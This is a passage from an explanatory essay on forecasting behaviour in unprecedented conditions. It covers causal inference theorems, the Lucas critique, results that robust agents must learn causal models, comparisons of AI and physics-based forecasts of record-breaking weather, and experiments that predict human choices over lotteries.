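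Suppose instead that Z is already 1 in 90% of patients, that treatment 1 works in 80% of those patients and treatment 0 in 30%, and that the second drug sets Z to 1 in the remaining 10%. Treatment 1 then works in at least 72% of all patients, even if it fails in everyone whose Z the drug changed. Treatment 0 works in at most 37% (27% + 10%), even if it succeeds in all of them. An observer can therefore be sure that a competent system will not choose treatment 0 when the second drug is given.

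The formula implies that this kind of certainty is possible only for fairly familiar conditions. If the decision has no effect on Z, the rival's lead can be no larger than the share of past cases with the value z, and for certainty it must exceed the share without z. So z must have been present in more than half of past cases. Past behaviour alone therefore never rules out any decision under a rare condition, such as a good outside offer, which was present in 0.5% of the colleague's weeks.

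The theorem also assumes that the agent always picks the option with the highest expected utility, that the observer can measure this utility, and that the agent is what Bellot and colleagues call grounded, meaning that its beliefs about the effects of its decisions match the real effects in the setting where it learned. Relaxing these assumptions makes the observer more uncertain. If the agent's beliefs may be slightly wrong (a distance of up to 0.1 between its probabilities and the true ones), the worst cases fall from −0.4 and −0.8 to −0.55 and −0.88. If the agent pursues a substitute for the measured goal, and nothing is known about how the two are related, past behaviour no longer limits the possibilities at all. Managers are usually close to this position, since they observe what people do but rarely what it was worth to them.

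An observer can predict even less when the change is unspecified. Bellot and colleagues prove that if an agent learns that something about Z has changed, but not how, an observer can't rule out any decision, whatever the record contains. For example, if a colleague hears only that "there will be changes to the pension scheme", what she does next depends on what she imagines the changes to be.

An observer can narrow the range by seeing the agent in several settings where someone has set some of the variables from outside. It also helps to know how the variables influence each other, for example that a particular common cause is absent. A manager who has worked with the colleague at two firms may therefore predict her better than one who has had twice as many meetings with her at a single firm.

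### Three levels of question

Bellot and colleagues trace the ambiguity to a general result called the causal hierarchy theorem. It divides questions into three levels, which Judea Pearl sets out in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018). Questions about association concern what you can infer about one thing from seeing another, such as a disease from a symptom. Questions about intervention concern what would happen if someone did something, such as taking aspirin. Counterfactual questions concern what would have happened if past events had been different.

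Answers at a higher level determine the answers at the levels below. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021) describes observation as just an empty intervention. The theorem, which Elias Bareinboim, Juan Correa, Duligur Ibeling and Thomas Icard published in 2022, concerns the opposite direction, and *Neural Causal Abstractions* (2024) restates it formally. For almost every structural causal model, there is another model that has the same answers to every question at a lower level but a different answer to some question at a higher level. "Almost every" means that the exceptions have measure zero, like a single point on a dartboard.

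The colleague's retention bonus illustrates the top of the hierarchy. In weeks with an offer, 73% of people like her resign without the bonus and 12% resign with it. A firm could confirm both figures by giving bonuses at random to thousands of employees. But suppose she had an offer and no bonus, and resigned. The probability that she would have resigned even with the bonus is 12/73, or about 16%, if a single mood each week governs her response either way, and 12% if separate, unrelated moods govern the two responses. The experiment would give the same results in both cases, because the same employee can't be observed both with and without a bonus in the same week.

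The theorem does not rule out causal knowledge. Lower-level data do not settle every higher-level question, but they may settle some. The theorem also applies to data without additional assumptions, and people make such assumptions constantly. A manager assumes that colleagues like money, dislike long commutes and care where their partners live. These assumptions come from knowing other people, and they allow a belief-desire model to produce a forecast where the log cannot. If they are false for this colleague, the manager will be confidently wrong about her.

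### The Lucas critique

Economists had already met this problem in forecasting how people respond to policy. Robert Lucas's 1976 paper *Econometric Policy Evaluation: A Critique* attacked the large statistical models that governments then used to compare policies. The models relied on relationships in historical data, such as how much households spent out of a given income. Lucas argued that such relationships result from people choosing what is best for them under the policy of the time. If the government changes the policy, people will choose differently, and the relationships will change too.

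The best-known example is the Phillips curve, the historical tendency for unemployment to be low when inflation was high. A government might accept permanently higher inflation in return for more jobs. But once firms expect the higher inflation, they plan for it and no longer have a reason to hire more people. The correlation was real, but the government couldn't rely on it when setting policy. Ragnar Frisch and Trygve Haavelmo had made similar arguments in 1938 and 1944, and Lucas used the point to reject the forecasting models of his day.

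In a common example, guards are the reason nobody has ever robbed Fort Knox, the US gold depository. The robbery record alone doesn't show this, because the count is zero whether the depository spent more or less on guards in a given year. Someone relying only on that record would find no link between guards and robberies, and could conclude that the depository should save money by dismissing all the guards. Anyone can infer the guards' effect by considering what a thief wants and believes.

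The critique applies to the colleague's firm as well. Suppose the firm finds that bonuses cut resignations from 73% to 12% among people with offers, and announces a bonus for anyone with an outside offer. If offers stay at 0.5% of weeks, the weekly chance of a resignation falls from 0.46% to 0.15%. But the announcement gives everyone a reason to seek an offer. If offers rise above about 3% of weeks, the firm will lose more people than before. The belief-desire model above would have missed this too, because it treated offers as something that happens to people.

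Lucas's remedy was to model people's preferences, the available technology and the limits on resources, which stay the same when policy changes. Economists came to call these "deep" parameters. If a model gets them right, economists can work out what each person would do under a new policy and add up the results.

Thomas Cooley, Stephen LeRoy and Neil Raymon argued that the method of policy evaluation proposed by Lucas and Thomas Sargent was itself open to the Lucas critique. Grossman, in *Counterfactuals, Forecasts, and Choice-Theoretic Modelling of Policy*, reports their argument and traces the inconsistency to a confusion between counterfactuals and forecasts. An economist may ask what would happen under a policy chosen freely from a list, but real policies also result from somebody's choices, and people with rational expectations would already have a view on which ones were likely. Grossman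 therefore proposes to model the choice of policy as well, which can improve forecasts but makes it harder to treat policy as something an adviser can set at will.

Some Keynesian economists, whose models Lucas was attacking, also questioned how much the problem mattered in practice. They looked for the shifts in behaviour that he described and concluded that these did not explain the high inflation and unemployment of the 1970s. Stanley Fischer remarked in 1996 that working econometricians routinely acknowledge the critique and then say either that it does not apply to them or that they have dealt with it.

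Deep parameters are also hard to identify, because different combinations of them can imply exactly the same relationships in the data. Economists need theory to choose between them, much as an observer of the medical system needs something besides its record. Whether a parameter is deep also depends on what changes. The colleague's liking for her work will probably survive a new bonus scheme, but it may not survive a new boss. It is therefore worth asking which changes a model of her would withstand, but the model is still preferable to counting quiet meetings, because that method would withstand fewer changes.

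### What a robust learner must have learned

Causal models are hard to get from records, but in an important sense a learner needs one to cope with new conditions. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) prove that any agent that makes good decisions under a large enough range of shifts must have learned an approximate causal model of whatever produces its data. They measure a decision by its regret, which is how far its expected utility falls short of the best possible. As regret approaches zero, the learned model approaches the true one.

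The Alignment Forum post *summary of robust agents learn causal world model* gives the intuition that, to get good results no matter how the world is disturbed, an agent has to account for whatever directly affects those results, whatever affects those causes, and so on.

The proof recovers the causal model from the agent's decisions by finding where they switch. Suppose a forecaster must predict either "resigns" or "stays" and wants to be right as often as possible. The forecaster is told that a colleague has a good offer, but that there is a chance r that her contract forbids her to leave this week. If r is small, the best prediction is "resigns". As r grows, the forecaster eventually switches to "stays", and at that point the chance of a resignation must be exactly one half. If the switch comes at r = 31.6%, then 68.4% times the chance that she leaves when free to do so is 50%. That chance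 is therefore 73%, a causal probability the forecaster never stated. Richens and Everitt show that with enough questions of this sort, one can recover the whole network of causes behind the outcome.

The result requires the agent to do well under all mixtures of what Richens and Everitt call local interventions, on every variable in the environment. A local intervention changes a variable in a way that does not depend on the others, such as fixing it, shifting it by a set amount or swapping yes for no. The agent is told which change has occurred, which strengthens the result because coping with unknown changes is at least as hard. The result also requires that the best decision depend on the environment, because otherwise the agent could ignore it, and that the agent's decision not affect the environment that determines its success. The last condition fits forecasting a resignation better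 than trying to prevent one, though Richens and Everitt expect the result to extend to both.

The theorem holds for almost all environments, with finely balanced exceptions. For instance, a variable might affect only how much an outcome varies and not its average, so no decision aimed at the best average would reveal it. When regret is small but not zero, the recovered model is approximate and may miss weak causal links.

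This is consistent with the causal hierarchy theorem, because decisions under many interventions contain far more information than passive records do. Together, the two results imply that if robustness requires a causal model, and passive training data fit several causal models equally well, then those data alone can't guarantee robustness. Richens and Everitt describe a system that learns to label things from their features. It may learn perfectly how labels and features go together and still be unable to tell from this whether the labels cause the features or the reverse, which it needs to know to cope with changes to either. Extra assumptions or data from changed conditions can supply the missing information.

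### New goals instead of new conditions

The 2025 follow-up by Richens and colleagues is about agents that can pursue many different goals in a world that stays the same. Their agents act on their surroundings, and the goals are sequences of steps, such as getting a machine into one state and then another. The depth of a goal, n, is its number of steps. The failure rate, δ, limits how far the agent's chance of success can fall below the best possible. If P is the true probability that an action leads from one state to another, then anyone who can question the agent about its choices can estimate P with an error of at most

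√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

Each question is a goal that the agent can meet in one of two ways. For example, the agent might have to take an action many times and commit at the start to either at most k successes or more than k. Its choice shows which result it treats as more likely, and varying k narrows down the probability that the action succeeds.

As n grows, the error shrinks, so an agent that can handle long tasks must have learned its surroundings accurately. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent that cares only about the next step does not need to learn these probabilities, and that they cannot be inferred from its choices. They tested the method on agents in a random artificial world with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violated the theorem's assumptions, but they still recovered the probabilities with a low average error.

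The formula allows much larger errors for rare events, relative to their probability. The colleague's resignation in an average week, for example, is a transition with a probability of 0.46%. Even if an agent does as well as possible on all goals of up to 50 steps, its error on that probability can still be 1.4 percentage points, three times the probability itself. The maximum error falls below the probability only when the goals reach about 440 steps. So an agent can be very capable without having learned much about unusual events.

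The assumptions about the world also limit how far the result applies to unprecedented events. The agent can see the full state of its surroundings, the probabilities never change, and every state can be reached from every other. An office where people resign for good violates the last assumption, and constant probabilities rule out changes in mechanism. The model the agent must learn is also weaker, because it covers what follows from each action but need not include which of two simultaneous variables causes the other. Richens and colleagues conclude that coping with new conditions requires strictly more causal knowledge than coping with new goals.

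Nayebi's *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) relaxes some of these conditions. Its results require good performance only on average, and they allow agents that choose partly at random. Some also cover agents that see only part of their surroundings, but those results show only that the agent must keep useful memories, not that it must model the full workings of the world. Nayebi treats each test as a bet between two incompatible outcomes. If one has a 90% chance and the other 10%, an agent with a regret of 5% can bet on the less likely outcome at most about 6% of the time. If the chances are 55% and 45%, it can do so more than a quarter of the time. A competent agent must therefore learn the distinctions that make a large difference to its results, but it can misjudge close calls. Nayebi also points out that no such theorem can show that an agent must tell apart situations that its goals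 never test. Even an agent that predicts the effects of every action perfectly cannot, in general, answer counterfactual questions.

These theorems assume that an agent is already robust or widely capable, so they do not show that any particular trained system has a causal model. Someone has to test each system to establish that it meets this assumption. Nobody can test a system on every mixture of interventions on every variable, and good scores on familiar data are not a substitute, as the planetary network of Vafa and colleagues showed. Richens and Everitt also say that training a system to do well in many environments gives it an incentive to learn a causal model but does not guarantee that it will.

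Looking inside a system can provide more direct evidence. Richens and Everitt cite work by Kenneth Li and colleagues, who studied a language model trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello and found a representation of the board inside it. When they altered that representation, the model's predictions changed to fit the altered board, even for positions not in its training data. This is good evidence, but only for one network and one game with fixed rules and a 64-square board. An employee deciding whether to resign is harder to represent, and much of what matters to her may never appear in the training data.

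## Weather forecasts of record-breaking events

Researchers can measure how far a weather event lies outside past data, which is hard to do for an event such as a colleague's resignation. If the hottest July noon at a location between 1979 and 2017 was 40°C, and a noon this July reaches 42°C, the new value exceeds the record by two degrees. Forecasters also have two kinds of model for the same event, one built from physical laws and one that learns patterns from past weather. Researchers can therefore compare the two on hundreds of thousands of broken records.

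A physics-based model divides the atmosphere into boxes and starts from an estimate of the temperature, pressure, wind and humidity in each one. It uses equations for the movement of air and heat to calculate how each box changes over the next few minutes, and repeats the calculation until it reaches the day being forecast. These equations don't change at a historical record, as Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) note in *Beyond the record*, so the model can produce 42°C in the same way as 35°C. Most of the research uses the physics-based model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. The centre runs the model once at high resolution, to produce a forecast known as HRES, and also runs a set of 50 parallel forecasts.

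A learned weather model is a neural network that takes a map of the whole atmosphere and predicts the map for 6 to 24 hours later, without using physical equations. Its developers train it on about 40 years of past weather and get longer forecasts by feeding each output back in as the next input. The best learned models now beat physics-based ones on average accuracy and need far less computing.

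*Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* (2026) points out that learned models rely on physics-based ones for their training data and usually for their starting conditions. The standard training archive, ERA5, reconstructs past weather by combining observations with a physics-based model. Comparing the two kinds of model therefore means comparing two ways of getting from today's weather to next week's.

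Learned models seem to forecast weather without having recovered the physical laws. In *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) trained networks to work out earlier weather from later weather. A physics-based model run backwards breaks down quickly, for much the same reason that nobody can unstir milk from coffee. A network did it with useful accuracy for 6.5 days into the past, compared with 9.1 days into the future. Tiny disturbances also grew more slowly in the learned models than they do in the atmosphere. They trace both results to training data that leave out small, fast motions of the air. The network learns how those motions usually affect the large-scale weather without reproducing them. This makes it accurate on ordinary days, but the usual effect may not hold in a record heatwave.

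### How learned models extrapolate

Decision trees are the learned models whose behavior beyond their training data is easiest to understand. A tree sorts each case through a series of yes-or-no questions, then predicts the average outcome of the training cases with the same answers. Suppose a tree predicts tomorrow's temperature from today's, and its last question is whether today was above 36°C. If the training days above 36°C were followed by days averaging 37°C, the tree forecasts 37°C after a day of 38°C, and also after a day of 48°C. Because its forecasts are averages of past outcomes, it can never forecast a temperature higher than the highest in its training data.

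Neural networks have no such strict limit, because they compute their answers by multiplying and adding. But Katie Kang and colleagues reported in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (2024) that many networks' predictions approach a constant as their inputs become less like the training data. This constant is the answer that would have scored best in training if the network had no access to the input. For a network trained on squared error, it is the average outcome. They also found that unfamiliar inputs tended to produce weaker signals inside the network, leaving its fixed terms to determine the answer.

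This tendency has exceptions, and it may not matter much for a weather model, because the model's input is a map of the whole globe, which can look ordinary apart from one record temperature.

Training on squared error has a more direct effect. Suppose today's weather is compatible with three equally likely temperatures for Saturday, 38, 40 and 44 degrees, at a place where the record is 42. A forecast of 44 would have an average squared error of 17.3, and a forecast of 42 would have 8. The mean of the three temperatures, 40.7, has the lowest possible average squared error, 6.2, so a network trained on squared error learns to forecast it. That forecast is below the record, although Saturday has a one-in-three chance of breaking the record. Even a network that had learned all it could about such days would never forecast a record for them.

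A single run of a physics-based model follows one possible course of the weather, so on such a day it might give 38, 40 or 44. Over 900 such days, the temperature would exceed the record on about 300. A network that forecasts the mean would predict no records. If the physics-based run were an independent draw from the same three temperatures, it would predict about 300 records, and about 100 of those predictions would be right.

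### A quarter of a million broken records

Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) made the first global comparison of physics-based and AI forecasts of record-breaking weather in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*. They divided the world's land, apart from Antarctica, into 244,450 squares. For each square and calendar month, they found the highest temperature, lowest temperature and strongest wind in the ERA5 archive from 1979 to 2017. In 2020, these were exceeded by 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. Fewer than one in a thousand of the temperatures they checked was a heat record. One heatwave can break the record in many neighbouring squares, so there were far fewer separate events than records.

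The comparison covered HRES and three learned models that each give a single value: GraphCast from Google DeepMind, Pangu-Weather from Huawei and FuXi from Fudan University. Over all the weather of 2020, the learned models did better than HRES on wind, and all except Pangu-Weather did better on temperature at most forecast lengths. But for record-breaking events, HRES had smaller errors for heat, cold and wind at nearly every forecast length. Its lead was largest for short-range forecasts and shrank beyond five days. The same pattern appeared in 2018 and across seasons and climate zones.

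The learned models also consistently underestimated how extreme records would be. Their forecasts were too cool for heat records, too warm for cold records and too calm for wind records, and they predicted too few records overall. Their errors grew almost linearly with the margin by which the old record was broken. Zhang and colleagues describe this as a soft cap near the most extreme value in the training data. HRES had a nearly constant error on cold records whatever the margin, and only a mild tendency to underestimate heat and wind. The learned models tended to miss the same records, possibly because they had learned from the same archive.

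Zhang and colleagues conclude that learned models have a structural problem with extrapolation. These models interpolate between past weather patterns, while a physics-based model can use its equations to predict weather outside those patterns.

However, averaging could produce much of the same pattern. If the hottest possibility for Saturday were 46 degrees instead of 44, the mean of the three temperatures would rise only from 40.7 to 41.3, and the forecast would fall short by 4.7 degrees on the day of the record instead of 3.3. Each extra degree in the hottest outcome adds a third of a degree to the mean and two-thirds of a degree to the shortfall. Van Velthoven and colleagues argue more generally that even a perfect forecast of the average will underestimate events that researchers picked because they were extreme, and will do so by more as the events get more extreme.

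### Taking the strongest storms out of the training data

A better test of extrapolation is to train the same model on data with and without a particular kind of event. Averaging affects both versions equally, so it can't explain a difference between them.

In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (2025), Y. Qiang Sun and colleagues trained several versions of FourCastNet, a machine-learning weather model, and tested them on real category 5 storms. They trained one version on all the data and another on data without any tropical cyclones in categories 3 to 5, the strongest on the usual five-point scale. The two versions were about equally accurate on the world's weather as a whole, so a standard accuracy test would not have distinguished them. But the version trained without strong storms could not forecast category 5 storms accurately. It did not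 extrapolate from the many weak cyclones in its training data to strong ones.

The team also removed the strong storms from the training data for one ocean at a time, either the North Atlantic or the western Pacific. These versions kept some skill at forecasting category 5 storms in that ocean because they had learned from strong storms in the other.

In April 2024, a storm flooded Dubai. According to the review *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (2026), the rainfall was roughly twice the region's largest amount in the training data. GraphCast and the European centre's own learned model, AIFS, still forecast it up to eight days ahead. The researchers who studied these forecasts attribute the success to storms with similar dynamics from other regions in the training data, and call this kind of generalisation "translocation". Their explanation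 fits the cyclone experiment well, though one rainstorm is limited evidence. A model trained only on Gulf weather would have been a useful comparison.

Learned models can sometimes produce storms stronger than any in their training data. *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (2026) describes StormGen, a program that generates artificial rainfall. Its developers removed from the training data all 96 storm periods with the most extreme combinations of duration and peak intensity, including Hurricane Harvey. They then gave the program the opening rainfall of each removed storm and a setting that specified an extreme storm. It produced 32 versions of each, and many of them fell in the range that the training data no longer covered. But the developers had set StormGen to produce extreme storms, whereas a forecaster needs to find out whether a storm will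 be extreme.

### Grading a forecast of a record

Judging forecasts only on days when a record fell can favour the worse forecaster. Someone who predicts a record every day will never miss one, and none of their false alarms will be counted. Statisticians call this the forecaster's dilemma. Zhang and colleagues knew about it and added other tests, including one that counted both misses and false alarms. HRES still performed better.

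Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026) later looked at the problem again in *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, comparing HRES with GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Microsoft's Aurora on the record-breaking events of 2022. The table gives their results for heat and wind forecasts one to ten days ahead.

| Record | Model | Records missed | Forecast records that did not occur | Records forecast for each one observed |
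|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat | HRES | 47% | 65% | 1.52 |
| Heat | GraphCast | 70% | 50% | 0.60 |
| Heat | Aurora | 73% | 29% | 0.38 |
| Heat | Pangu-Weather | 82% | 50% | 0.37 |
| Wind | HRES | 62% | 62% | 0.99 |
| Wind | GraphCast | 91% | 68% | 0.27 |
| Wind | Aurora | 90% | 36% | 0.15 |
| Wind | Pangu-Weather | 96% | 76% | 0.18 |

HRES missed the fewest records, but it forecast 50% more heat records than occurred, and about two-thirds of its heat-record forecasts were wrong. Aurora forecast few records, and its heat-record forecasts were usually right. Which model is better depends on how much harm missed records and false alarms each cause.

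When Biegert and colleagues scored only the days of actual records, HRES was generally best, matching the earlier result. When they used a score that also counted false alarms, HRES did considerably worse than all three learned models in the longer forecasts. That score is biased too. If the record is 42 degrees, it penalises a forecast of 43 on a day that reaches 41 three times as much as a forecast of 41 on a day that reaches 43. A city deciding whether to open cooling centres would probably want missed records to be penalised more than false alarms.

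The group also separated two reasons for a bad score, correctable errors and a lack of information. A thermometer that always reads two degrees low contains as much information as a correct one, because anyone who knows about the error can fix it. The four models had roughly the same information about coming extremes, with Pangu-Weather somewhat behind. Most of the difference in their scores came from correctable errors in how often and how strongly they forecast records. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026), an earlier study from the same group, corrected each model in the same way before scoring it, and GraphCast then beat HRES for every variable, type of record and forecast length considered. The researchers fitted the corrections to the same data they used for scoring, so these scores are an upper limit on what a forecaster could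 achieve in advance.

Averaging explains why learned models forecast too few records, but it doesn't fully explain why HRES had smaller errors on the days when records fell. On the Saturdays that reach 44 degrees, the mean forecast of 40.7 is off by 3.3 degrees, while a run drawn at random from the three temperatures has a root mean square error of about 4.2 degrees. HRES must therefore have had some further advantage. It may have been biased towards extremes, as it was for heat in 2022. The data used as the truth came from its own system, which may have favoured it. Or the learned models may really have been worse at forecasting records.

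### Forecasts that give a range of outcomes

The simplest way to avoid the averaging problem is to use learned models that make probabilistic forecasts, which give chances for many outcomes. These usually come from an ensemble, a set of separate forecasts for the same day. The European centre creates its ensemble by running the physics-based model from slightly different starting conditions. GenCast, from Google DeepMind, refines random noise into a possible weather map, then repeats this with new noise. WeatherNext 2, from the same company, adds random variations inside four separately trained networks.

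For the Saturday with three possible temperatures, a good ensemble would have about a third of its members at 44 degrees, giving a one-in-three chance of a record. Forecasters often grade such forecasts with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Over many Saturdays like this, the one-in-three forecast scores 0.22 on average, where lower is better. The mean forecast, read as "no record", scores 0.33. A single run drawn at random scores 0.44, because it produces false alarms as well as misses.

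In *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat extremes*, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) compared two AI ensembles, GenCast and WeatherNext 2, with the European ensemble on forecasts of heat over land in 2022, up to five days ahead. Three days ahead, WeatherNext 2's Brier score for record heat was 24% better than the European ensemble's, and GenCast's was 21% better. Between 39% and 45% of the records were hotter than every member of the European ensemble, compared with 9% to 17% for WeatherNext 2 and 11% to 21% for GenCast.

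London on 19 July 2022 was one of these cases. All the models gave similar forecasts four and a half days ahead. As the day approached, the European ensemble settled below the temperature London reached, and every member's forecast was still too low 12 hours ahead. The learned ensembles, especially GenCast, continued to assign substantial probability to temperatures near the true value.

Weather services rarely publish raw ensembles, so Wessel and colleagues also tested the European ensemble after a standard statistical correction based on its past errors. The corrected version missed about as few records as the learned models, with 9% to 16% of records falling above all its members. Its Brier score was still worse, partly because it now forecast too many records. Much of the European ensemble's trouble with record heat was therefore a systematic error that statistics could correct. This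 is surprising, because a physics-based model might be expected to have the advantage on new events.

Van Velthoven and colleagues tested four learned ensembles on heat, cold and wind in 2022, using a coarser grid and records from 1979 to 2021. They measured how far each event went beyond the old record in units of the usual year-to-year variation in the extreme for that place and month. For heat two days ahead, the learned ensembles improved on the European ensemble by 18% to 34% on a score that covers both the chance and the size of a record. The improvement rose to 55% to 62% for heat at least two units beyond the record. If the learned forecasts were capped near the old record, the improvement would be expected to shrink for these events.

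Most of that large improvement came from days when the heat did not go two units beyond the record, because the European ensemble forecast such heat about eight times as often as it occurred. It occurred in only 28 cases, and neighbouring squares may have shared the same heatwave. On those cases, WeatherNext 2 was about 18% worse than the European ensemble on a score covering its whole range of forecasts. Avoiding false alarms is part of forecasting rare events, but it is different from predicting the events themselves. The evidence for the learned models was stronger for cold. All four did better on the extreme cold that occurred, and WeatherNext 2's average penalty on those cases was about half the European ensemble's.

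Results for wind were mixed. One of the four models, a small version of GenCast, did worse than the European ensemble throughout. Ten days ahead and two units beyond the record, only ArchesWeatherGen still beat the European ensemble on the score for both chance and size. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard et al., 2026) reports a similar weakness in forecasts of tropical cyclones. WeatherNext 2 forecast the storm's position better than the European ensemble for about 90% of the 41 storms scored from 2025. But its peak winds were too weak at short and medium range, while the European ensemble's stayed within 10% of the reference. ERA5 understates the peak winds of cyclones, and storms in the learned models stayed close to ERA5 in strength even after further training on a better source.

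The studies also differ on which records fell, depending on the estimate of the true weather they use. ERA5 is one such estimate, and the starting conditions for HRES are another. For 2022, Wessel and colleagues found 622,799 cases of record heat in ERA5 and 795,818 in the HRES starting conditions, but only 317,268 were in both. The learned ensembles were clearly ahead when the HRES starting conditions counted as the truth, but with ERA5 they were ahead on some measures and behind on others. Van Velthoven and colleagues re-examined the single-value forecasts of 2020 and found that changing only the reference data could reverse the ranking for temperature. For wind, HRES had smaller errors on observed records with either source.

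Thermometer readings from 5,778 weather stations provide a more independent check. At these stations, WeatherNext 2 improved the Brier score for record heat by 10% at three days ahead and by 19% at three and a half days. Even so, 50% to 52% of the station records were hotter than every member of the learned ensembles, compared with 62% to 63% for the European ensemble.

The October 2026 studies narrow the finding of Zhang and colleagues more than they overturn it. Learned models that give a single value do forecast too few records, which matters to anyone issuing warnings from them. The broader claim that learned models can't forecast beyond the historical record no longer looks right for heat, and probably isn't right for cold. The question is still open for wind. None of these studies removed a kind of event from the training data, and many of the records they tested may have had close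 parallels elsewhere in the world. The cyclone experiment, in which the learned model failed, is therefore still the best evidence on weather that is new everywhere.

### Adding simulated extremes

To improve learned models' forecasts of events unlike any in their training data, Zhang and colleagues suggest adding simulated extremes to that data, because a physics-based model can produce any number of plausible heatwaves and storms that have not yet happened. They point out that FourCastNet forecast cyclones much better when its training data included strong ones. This shows that examples help, but those examples came from the historical archive, and simulated ones would also have to be realistic.

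Simulating extreme heatwaves takes a lot of computing, because most simulated summers don't contain one. Lancelin, Wikner and colleagues (2025) describe a method that needs less in *AI-Boosted Rare Event Sampling to Characterize Extreme Weather*. They ran 400 copies of a simplified climate model through July. At intervals, a machine-learning model predicted which copies were heading towards a heatwave, and the program duplicated those and stopped some of the others. The researchers kept track of the duplications so that they could still work out how rare each heatwave was. Comparison with 50,000 ordinary runs showed that their estimates were accurate for events expected once in 50,000 years. Without the duplication, 400 runs gave accurate estimates only for events no rarer than about once in 50 years.

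The same study tested the learned model alone, after training it on 100 years of weather simulated by the climate model. The learned model got the frequency of heatwaves wrong, even for those expected about once a decade. It was accurate enough to identify which runs were getting hotter, but the physics-based model was still needed to simulate the heatwaves. The researchers propose training learned models on such collections of simulated extremes but have not yet tested this.

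Other methods start from a real storm. In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) used Hurricane Fiona, which moved north over the Atlantic in 2022. They made small changes to its starting conditions until the storm followed a path in a weather model like that of Hurricane Sandy, which hit the US East Coast in 2012. The altered storm's central pressure was more than 20 hectopascals lower than Sandy's, making it stronger by that measure. They found similar alternatives for four other Atlantic hurricanes.

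Forecasters can also combine learned and physics-based models. The review that discusses Dubai describes a regional physics-based model that used forecasts of the surrounding weather from Pangu-Weather, a learned model, during the July 2023 floods in North China. It gave useful forecasts of 400 mm of rain 8.5 days ahead, compared with 3 days when a physics-based global model supplied the surrounding weather. The learned model predicted the large-scale weather, where patterns are plentiful, and the regional model calculated the extreme rain.

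All these methods depend on the physics-based model being right about events nobody has observed. Lancelin and colleagues did not examine how closely the extremes in their simplified model match real ones. A model trained on simulated storms will inherit any errors in them.

### From weather to people

The problem with averages applies to people in almost the same way. "Fine, busy" can be the best single guess at a colleague's next answer even in a week when she has a 30% chance of resigning, so a useful forecast also gives the chance of each important answer. The forecaster's dilemma applies too, since a firm that checks predictions only for employees who left will favour the manager who always predicts departures. Examples of other people resigning can help a predictor in the same way that examples of storms like Dubai's from elsewhere help a weather model.

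Training on simulated extremes is much harder to transfer to predictions about people. Air obeys the same laws at 44 degrees as at 38, and physicists know those laws well enough to compute storms that have never happened. Nobody has equations for why people leave their jobs, and the causes can change, for example if the colleague stops caring about promotion. Weather services also measure the atmosphere many times a day, whereas a manager mostly learns what the colleague wants from what she chooses to mention. Resignations in a simulator of employees would follow from the programmer's beliefs about why people leave, and a model trained on them would reproduce those beliefs. To test such beliefs, researchers have to put people in unfamiliar situations and see what they choose.

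## Experiments on human choice in new settings

Economists have put people in unfamiliar situations for decades, mostly by offering them gambles. A gamble differs greatly from a resignation, but an experimenter can easily invent one that nobody has faced before and compare the participant's numerical answer with a forecast. The standard theories of gambling are also small belief-desire models, in which a person believes the stated odds, wants money, and chooses accordingly.

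These theories have a fixed form with a few adjustable numbers, whereas a machine-learning algorithm can fit almost any pattern in the answers. If a theory gets something right about how people choose, it should lose less accuracy than the algorithm when the people or the gambles change.

### Pricing a coin toss

Suppose a coin toss pays $10 on heads and nothing on tails. An experimenter asks a participant what sure payment would be worth as much to her as the toss, and she answers $3, which economists call her certainty equivalent. The toss pays $5 on average, so she would give up $2 to avoid the risk.

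Expected utility theory explains her answer by assuming that each extra dollar is worth less to her than the last. In a common version, z dollars have a utility of z^α, where α is the only parameter to fit, and the utility of a lottery is the average utility of its prizes, weighted by their probabilities. With α at 0.576, the toss has a utility of 0.5 × 10^0.576, or 1.88, the same as a sure $3.

In cumulative prospect theory, which grew out of work by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, people also misjudge probabilities and treat losses differently from gains. The theory replaces the probability p of the larger prize with a weight, δp^γ/(δp^γ + (1 − p)^γ), and gives the smaller prize the remaining weight. Its four fitted parameters are δ, γ, and separate exponents for gains and losses. An alternative explanation for the $3 is that the participant may value every dollar equally but treat a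 50% chance as if it were 30%, which the formula gives when δ is 3/7.

A random forest averages the predictions of many decision trees, each trained on a different random sample of the data. It contains no assumptions about money or odds. If the $3 answer is its only training data, every tree will predict $3 for every lottery.

Now the experimenter offers a new lottery, with a 10% chance of $20 and a 90% chance of $10. Expected utility theory predicts a certainty equivalent of $10.87, and prospect theory predicts $10.45 (with γ at 1). The forest still predicts $3, although the lottery cannot pay less than $10. The two theories explain the participant's earlier answer of $3 differently, but both require a lottery's value to lie between its smallest and largest prizes, which here keeps their predictions close. A forest trained on thousands of varied lotteries would do far better than this one,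 so the comparison needs real data.

### Predicting one group from another

The economists Isaiah Andrews, Drew Fudenberg, Lihua Lei, Annie Liang and Chaofeng Wu made the comparison using certainty equivalents from 44 subject pools, most of which consisted of the participants in one experiment or one country. The data came from 14 papers, one of which supplied 30 pools, each from a different country. The pools contained between 72 and 8,906 answers, with an average of about 2,750. All the lotteries had two possible prizes, which the team converted to dollars.

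The researchers first tested each method within a single pool, training it on nine-tenths of the answers and predicting the rest. The random forest and another flexible algorithm, kernel regression, which relies most on answers to similar lotteries, both beat the two theories in 38 of the 44 pools, but by a small margin. On average, prospect theory's error was 6% larger than the forest's, and expected utility theory's was 21% larger.

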